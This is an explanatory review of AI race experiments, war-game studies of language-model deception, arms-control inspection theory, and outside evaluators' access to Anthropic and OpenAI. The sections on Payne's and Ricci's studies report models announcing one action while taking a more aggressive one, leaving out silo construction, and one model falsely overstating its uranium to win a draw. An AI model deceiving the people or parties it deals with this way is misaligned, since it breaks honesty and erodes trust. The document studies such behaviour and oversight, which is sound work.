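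In a safer design, ordinary software keeps the full record and sends each player only what that player is allowed to know. It can also do the arithmetic. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the rules of a simple AI race. The model recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. Today's best models would presumably do much better, but organisers should check this before they trust a model to referee.

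### How often do language models mislead a rival?

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model announced an action and privately chose its actual one, which the rules allowed to be different. Actions matched announcements 72 to 75 per cent of the time for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, and 50 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

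Claude's announcements were most reliable when little was at stake, with 84 per cent matching its actions. Once a crisis turned nuclear, most of its actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Payne thinks Claude was building trust to exploit it. That is possible, but in the reasoning Payne quotes, Claude only explains why it escalated and doesn't mention misleading anyone.

In other mismatches, a model threatened more than it carried out. In one game, GPT-5.2 announced a serious escalation and then held back. On the next turn it announced and chose a large nuclear campaign, which a random accident built into the game turned into all-out nuclear war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's habit of not doing what it said, so the earlier bluff had made an honest threat less believable.

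Ricci (2026), in *Age of LLM*, studied 15 models in 54 two-player war games. Each side could see only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings, and never the other side's stock of uranium. To launch a nuclear weapon, a side needed enough uranium, a finished silo and the location of the enemy's base. Each side could also send its opponent a message each turn.

| What the model did that turn | How often its message said so |
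|---|---|
| Built a silo | 14% |
| Attacked | 22% |
| Built tanks | 41% |
| Launched a nuclear weapon | 48% |

In 36 per cent of the turns when a model built a silo, its message was calm or about the economy. Nobody had told the models to hide their silos. Ricci is cautious about the motive, because messages were optional and leaving out the silo may not have been deliberate. The program that classified the messages looked for keywords, so it could also have missed indirect references.

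One model did make a false claim about its secret stock. DeepSeek V4 Pro told GLM 5.2 that it had 25 units of uranium, enough for a bomb, when it had 24. GLM 5.2, which had only 11, accepted a draw. This was the only one of 14 peace offers to be accepted. The claim was nearly true, so GLM 5.2 might have made the same choice if it had known the real number.

These figures can't be combined into a single rate of deception. Payne counted differences between announcements and actions, whereas Ricci mostly counted things that models failed to mention. Both studies also gave models an easy way to say one thing and do another, so they show that models will do this in a game but not how often models would do it elsewhere.

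### Do messages between rivals prevent attacks?

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) put language models in a simpler conflict and changed one feature at a time. In each period, every player chose whether to attack, and the first attack ended the game. A player did best by attacking a rival that held back, and worst by holding back and being attacked. Four models played 20 games each under every set of rules.

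| Rules | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length, no messages | 65% |
| Three players | 81.3% |
| Players know there are 10 periods | 100% |
| Players can send public messages | 42.5% |

Players chose their first move and wrote their first message at the same time, so nobody had read a message before making that move. Chupilkin's averages imply that all but about one of the 34 wars in the games with messages began in the first period. The models were therefore more peaceful mainly because they knew they would be able to communicate, or because the instructions mentioned it, rather than because the messages reassured them. The experiment provides little evidence about whether a rival's words can be trusted.

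### What happened when people raced each other?

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited 471 people online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company in a race against one other participant.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. The choices also earned money straight away, in experimental units worth two pence each (the first player's earnings come first):

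| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, which gives an average of nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, and tied players got 50 each.

Only a player who won or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything, including the money from earlier rounds. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. For example, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 45 per cent chance of a setback in the highest-risk group.

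| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices after the first round |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The researchers had planned to compare only the 60 and 90 per cent groups, and found no significant difference between them. They added the 10 per cent group after seeing how people behaved. Its members chose Unsafe more often, by about a third of a standard deviation, a difference that was only just statistically significant. People's willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices in the race.

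The payoffs may explain why such a large increase in risk made so little difference. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe ties and earns 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins outright and, even in the highest-risk group, has only a 10 per cent chance of a setback and earns 99 units on average. A little risk was therefore very profitable in every group, although choosing Unsafe every time was a bad idea in the 90 per cent group.

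### Did falling behind make people less careful?

The experiment's best-known findings come from analyses the researchers did not plan in advance. People were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In one analysis, this multiplied the odds by about 2.4, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 70 per cent. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later, though this effect was smaller and less certain.

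The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. In the most detailed analysis, each step a player was ahead reduced that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but only if both players had just chosen Safe. The estimates suggest that players who had chosen Unsafe were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were ahead.

Another analysis allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the race. In it, neither the rival's last move nor the player's position had a statistically significant effect, though both came close. Some of the apparent copying between players may therefore come from differences between careful and reckless pairs.

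After each round, the screen showed both players' choices, earnings, progress and accumulated risk. The only thing a player couldn't see was the rival's current choice. The experiment therefore shows how people behave in an open race, but not whether secrecy would make them more careful, because no group raced without this information.

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. People also varied much more in how they played than individual models, which tended to repeat a few patterns. A simulation with many copies of one model is therefore a poor substitute for a group of people.

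A small change to the instructions could reverse the effect of falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last. But when the instructions described its company's executive as very willing to take risks, it chose Unsafe 63 per cent of the time in the lead and 50 per cent in last place.

### Which findings depend on the rules?

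Knowing when a game will end seems to make rivals more aggressive in several studies. All of Chupilkin's games ended in war when the players knew which period would be the last. In Payne's study, GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games against other models, but won six of eight with a deadline because it became much more willing to escalate. The games with deadlines also used different crisis scenarios, so the deadlines may not be the only cause. Teams in Intelligence Rising also betrayed each other near the end of the game.

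Both people and models will hide hostile preparations when a game lets them, but how often they do so, and whether surprise attacks succeed, depends heavily on the rules. In *Age of LLM*, 46 games ended with a nuclear strike, and the loser never launched a weapon of its own in any of them. Ricci attributes this mainly to the rules, which kept a launch secret until it was too late to respond.

The link between falling behind and taking risks is less consistent. In some of the human data and some of the language models' races, those who were behind took more risks, and runners-up in Intelligence Rising sometimes attacked the leader. But in the same data, some leaders took more risks than those behind them.

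### How could an experiment isolate secrecy?

It would take many sessions of a large role-play to measure the effect of secrecy. Girven reports that one team ran 52 sessions in a year of a two-hour exercise about AGI crises. With 26 open sessions and 26 secret ones, researchers could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as agreements failing in 30 per cent of open sessions and 70 per cent of secret ones.

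The race in the "Falling Behind" experiment would be a better starting point, because it is short and has fixed payoffs. Researchers could randomly assign pairs to three groups:

| Group | What players see of their rival |
|---|---|
| Open | Every past choice and current progress |
| Delayed | The same information, two rounds late |
| Secret | Nothing until the race ends |

Every group would have the same rules, risk and mix of race lengths. Researchers would also have to withhold each round's earnings until the end, because a player who chose Safe and earned 0.6 units would otherwise know that the rival had chosen Unsafe. They would change the rules in every group so that a setback wiped out both players' earnings, since a disaster in the formal models of AI races harms everyone.

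Some pairs in each group should start level and others with one player well ahead. This would test those models' prediction that openness makes close races more dangerous and uneven ones safer. To detect a difference of about eight percentage points, like the one between the 10 and 60 per cent risk groups, the experiment would need roughly 135 to 270 people in each group, depending on how similarly the two members of a pair behave.

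The researchers could also ask players in every group to guess their rival's last choice. If players in the secret group chose Unsafe more often than players in the open group and overestimated how often their rivals chose it, fear of what they couldn't see would be a likely reason. If they chose it less often, that would suggest that seeing a rival take risks encourages people to do the same.

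## What can be disclosed without giving the work away?

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* found that competitors hold back more easily when each can soon see what the other has done. Inspections would let them see this, but states seldom allow them, and Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Inspectors who confirm that a military base contains no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base, or how weak the country's other forces are. Coe and Vaynman call this the *transparency–security trade-off*. An inspector in an AI data centre could likewise learn a training method worth copying or find a weakness that a saboteur could exploit.

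Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating can't by itself explain the lack of agreements, because a state that wanted to prove its honesty could let the other side inspect anything it liked. In their model, if inspections revealed nothing of military value besides whether a state was complying, two states could always make a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. In Gan's model, a pause breaks down when monitoring becomes too expensive. Coe and Vaynman treat that expense as negligible next to the cost of an arms race, and argue that states avoid agreements because of what else inspectors might learn.

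### How much should inspectors see?

In Coe and Vaynman's model, state B might build new weapons and state A wants to prevent it. Building in secret costs B an amount *k* in each period and succeeds with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed, A still detects the attempt with probability τ. B keeps to a deal only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ(*W* − *V*) − *k*.

Here δ is the value of a payoff in the next period compared with the same payoff now, and *S* is the two states' combined gain from the deal. *W* is what B would get from a conflict once it had the weapons, and *V* is what B gets if the deal collapses. The left side is the reward B risks losing by cheating, and the right side is what B expects to gain.

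Suppose, with invented numbers, that each period of peace is worth 1 to the two states together and the discount factor δ is 0.9, so lasting peace is worth 10. Without a deal, A attacks at once, which leaves A with 6 and B with 2. With the new weapons, B would get 7 from a conflict. Trying to build them lowers B's payoff by 0.2 per period and succeeds 30 per cent of the time. B keeps to the deal if A has at least a 48 per cent chance of detecting a failed attempt. If A's spies and satellites give it only a 20 per cent chance, B has to admit inspectors.

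But inspections may also improve A's prospects in a conflict. Once a conflict is worth more than about 6.7 to A, the deal can't give A enough to stop it from attacking and still leave B enough to keep allowing inspections. The table assumes that B loses whatever A gains.

| A's military gain from each extra 10 percentage points of detection | Detection needed to deter B | Most detection B can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
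|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 100% | Yes |
| 0.1 | 56% | 92% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 70% | 56% | No |

The detection needed to deter B rises because inspections weaken B, which makes the new weapons more valuable to it.

One of Coe and Vaynman's cases is Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996. It still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Other countries therefore never got enough evidence that the programmes had ended, which contributed to the 2003 war. So a government that refuses to let inspectors into its AI data centres isn't necessarily breaking an agreement.

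The great powers' most successful agreement between the world wars limited only the building of large warships, which spies could count without inspections. AI is a harder case because training a dangerous model looks much like training a harmless one, and the same building may hold trade secrets and customers' data. Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse when the restricted work resembles civilian work and when other secrets are in the same place. However, private companies own most large American data centres, and inspections of civilian sites in a country with a free press give away less. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which would also reduce what inspections give away.

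Politics can matter as well as technology. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman's later book argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make rivals more willing to agree.

### What METR can see and publish at Anthropic

AI companies have started to let a few outsiders read confidential material and publish their conclusions about it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company shows evaluators some evidence about safety instead of publishing it, because the evidence would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training.

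In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customers' data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions. METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

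Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators in a planned middle tier will see more and will be able to publish without permission, subject to redactions.

METR has also worked at Anthropic on looser terms. In an 11-week investigation that began before the October arrangement, it examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to say so, and listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Redactions had mattered much less in METR's study of four companies that spring. METR's *Frontier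 Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, they covered nothing important to its conclusions.

Even so, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It also revealed three unreleased models, which had finished training in July, August to September, and September to October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The public learned of these models when the assessment came out on 5 November, roughly one to four months after their training ended.

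On the same day, METR published a review that partly disagreed with Anthropic, its host. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers who can't see the evidence have to decide how far to trust METR, but they know that an informed outsider disagreed.

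### What OpenAI's assessors can see and publish

Sam Altman promised in September 2026 that OpenAI would also give evaluators access like an employee's. The company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators can get source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and records from monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

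Six Apollo researchers will spend four months at OpenAI checking whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can redact confidential information from the researchers' two public reports, including evidence for their conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

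The other three agreements differ a good deal. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests, but can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI can ask the assessors to delay publication, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). This is weaker than a veto, but internal models have tended to be only a few months ahead of public ones, so even a short delay could cause a warning about a model to come after the model's release.

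OpenAI's arrangement differs most from Anthropic's with METR in what assessors can find by chance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo can talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved. It can't publish what they say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI won't confirm something, Apollo can say so.

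OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Its approach may work well for testing a specific claim, such as that training didn't reward a model for deceiving people, but it is much less likely to uncover a problem that nobody listed in the agreement. thezvi notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

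### Would evaluators go easy on a company or leak its secrets?

An evaluator that depends on a company for access or money has a reason to go easy on it. Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators, which some critics compare to conflicts of interest in accounting. METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. But Anthropic and Accenture, another of its evaluators, have each committed at least $1 billion to developing safeguards together. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

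METR's record so far is evidence against capture. Besides its dissent in November, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, then published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to the report. But disagreement about an early warning does a company little harm, and nobody has yet seen what happens when an evaluator concludes that a company should cancel a profitable model.

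UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations. The agreement would better protect against capture if someone other than the companies assigned the evaluators.

Leaks are a reasonable worry too, especially as METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. METR (2026) sorts its confidential information into six levels. Only researchers directly involved with an unreleased model know about it, and they refer to it by a codename. These rules can't stop someone determined to leak. But a company's own researchers know the same secrets and can leave for a competitor, so giving six more people access probably adds little to the risk.

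METR's work with both Anthropic and OpenAI could be an advantage. If the two companies agreed to pace themselves, METR could tell each whether the other was complying without revealing how either trains its models.

### Does disclosure help rivals go faster?

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's November assessment in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that publishing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research could give others "a roadmap", which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

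His argument is strong for methods, because competitors can use a method as soon as they understand it, but weaker for conclusions. METR did disclose that AI itself, rather than faster growth in training compute, caused most of the acceleration. This could help a rival decide where to invest, but it would hardly surprise companies that already use AI agents for research.

Disclosing a result without the method behind it can still speed up a race by frightening rivals. A rival that learns that Anthropic is progressing nearly twice as fast as before may cut corners to keep up. In the 2013 race model, this kind of news makes close races more dangerous. Companies could reduce the problem by disclosing whether they have kept to an agreed limit instead of how capable their models are. If a company has kept to the limit, its rivals would learn that they don't need to hurry, but little else about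 its work.

### What must companies tell governments?

Governments can demand information that companies would not publish. California's SB 53 applies its strictest rules to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

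| Rules | What the government receives | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of risks from internal use; reports of critical safety incidents | Summaries every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Took effect on 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Reports of safety incidents | Within 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
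| EU code of practice | A report on each of the most capable models, covering its risks and safeguards; reports of serious incidents | Normally before the model goes on the market; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Voluntary, but regulators have had power since August 2026 to enforce the AI Act, the law behind it |

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make large developers publish their safety policies. The Trump administration has pressed for a federal law that would override state rules on AI.

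California's rule deals with internal models most directly, but its quarterly summaries may come late. Suppose a company finishes models at random times during the quarter and releases each one two months later. About a third would be released before the next summary was due. The summaries also cover the company's own assessments, so officials learn only about dangers that the company has examined.

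The EU's main report covers models placed on the market, so a company that keeps a model entirely for its own use may not have to send one. However, the AI Act requires developers to notify regulators within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a computing threshold, and they can learn this before training ends.

California exempts companies' summaries and incident reports from public-records requests, and state officials are to publish only anonymised information about incidents, once a year from 2027. This confidentiality protects trade secrets and gives companies less reason to leave things out. But competitors can't see the reports either, so the reports can't reassure them that a rival is limiting its work. To provide that reassurance, officials would have to announce whether each company had kept to a limit, and foreign rivals would have to believe them.

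### What happens to employees who speak to outsiders?

An employee can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. If staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents report a serious danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, SB 53 forbids the developer from punishing them. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company. The law doesn't protect reports to outside evaluators or journalists.

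That omission is relevant to a dispute at OpenAI. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

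The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with them. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved in METR's report on the Hugging Face attack.

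Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the policies and what the researchers sent. Both could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right, because staff who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. OpenAI's assessors already have limited ways to learn from them. A written list of what employees can share with evaluators without asking permission would help even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct.

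All three researchers later criticised the terms OpenAI gave its four assessors. Balesni recalled that during his last week at the company, outside auditors were negotiating over small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them employee-like access.

### Proving a fact about computing without showing the model

People who inspect a data centre will always learn more than they need to. Governments might avoid this by having machines do the checking. A state could then prove, for example, that it hadn't trained any model above an agreed size, while keeping its models and methods secret.

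In a basic version of the scheme that Harack and colleagues propose, a device in each data centre regularly records a *hash* of the work the chips are doing. A hash is a short code computed from data. Changing the data changes the code, but nobody can recover the data from the code. The developer keeps the full records of its work.

Later, the developer sends encrypted records to a separate data centre that both countries trust. A program that both have examined picks portions at random, repeats the calculations and compares the results with the hashes. It also checks that the work followed the rules. The other country receives only a yes or a no. If 1 per cent of the portions broke the rules, a random check of 300 portions would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation.

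The method has several weak points. Both sides have to trust the devices and the program, so each needs to examine them for hidden flaws. A single yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but a country that could ask thousands of questions might piece together a secret. Proving that something never happened is also much harder than proving that it did, because the records have to cover everything the answering country's chips did, including chips it never declared.

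Harack and colleagues think countries can already verify some simpler agreements, such as pooling resources for a shared AI project. In July 2025, they estimated that it would take five years of serious effort before countries could verify rules about work inside data centres. If that effort had begun immediately, it would finish in mid-2030, the year the AI Futures Project expects superintelligence unless governments intervene. Countries that wanted such rules sooner would have to rely more on human inspectors and accept that the inspectors might learn too much.
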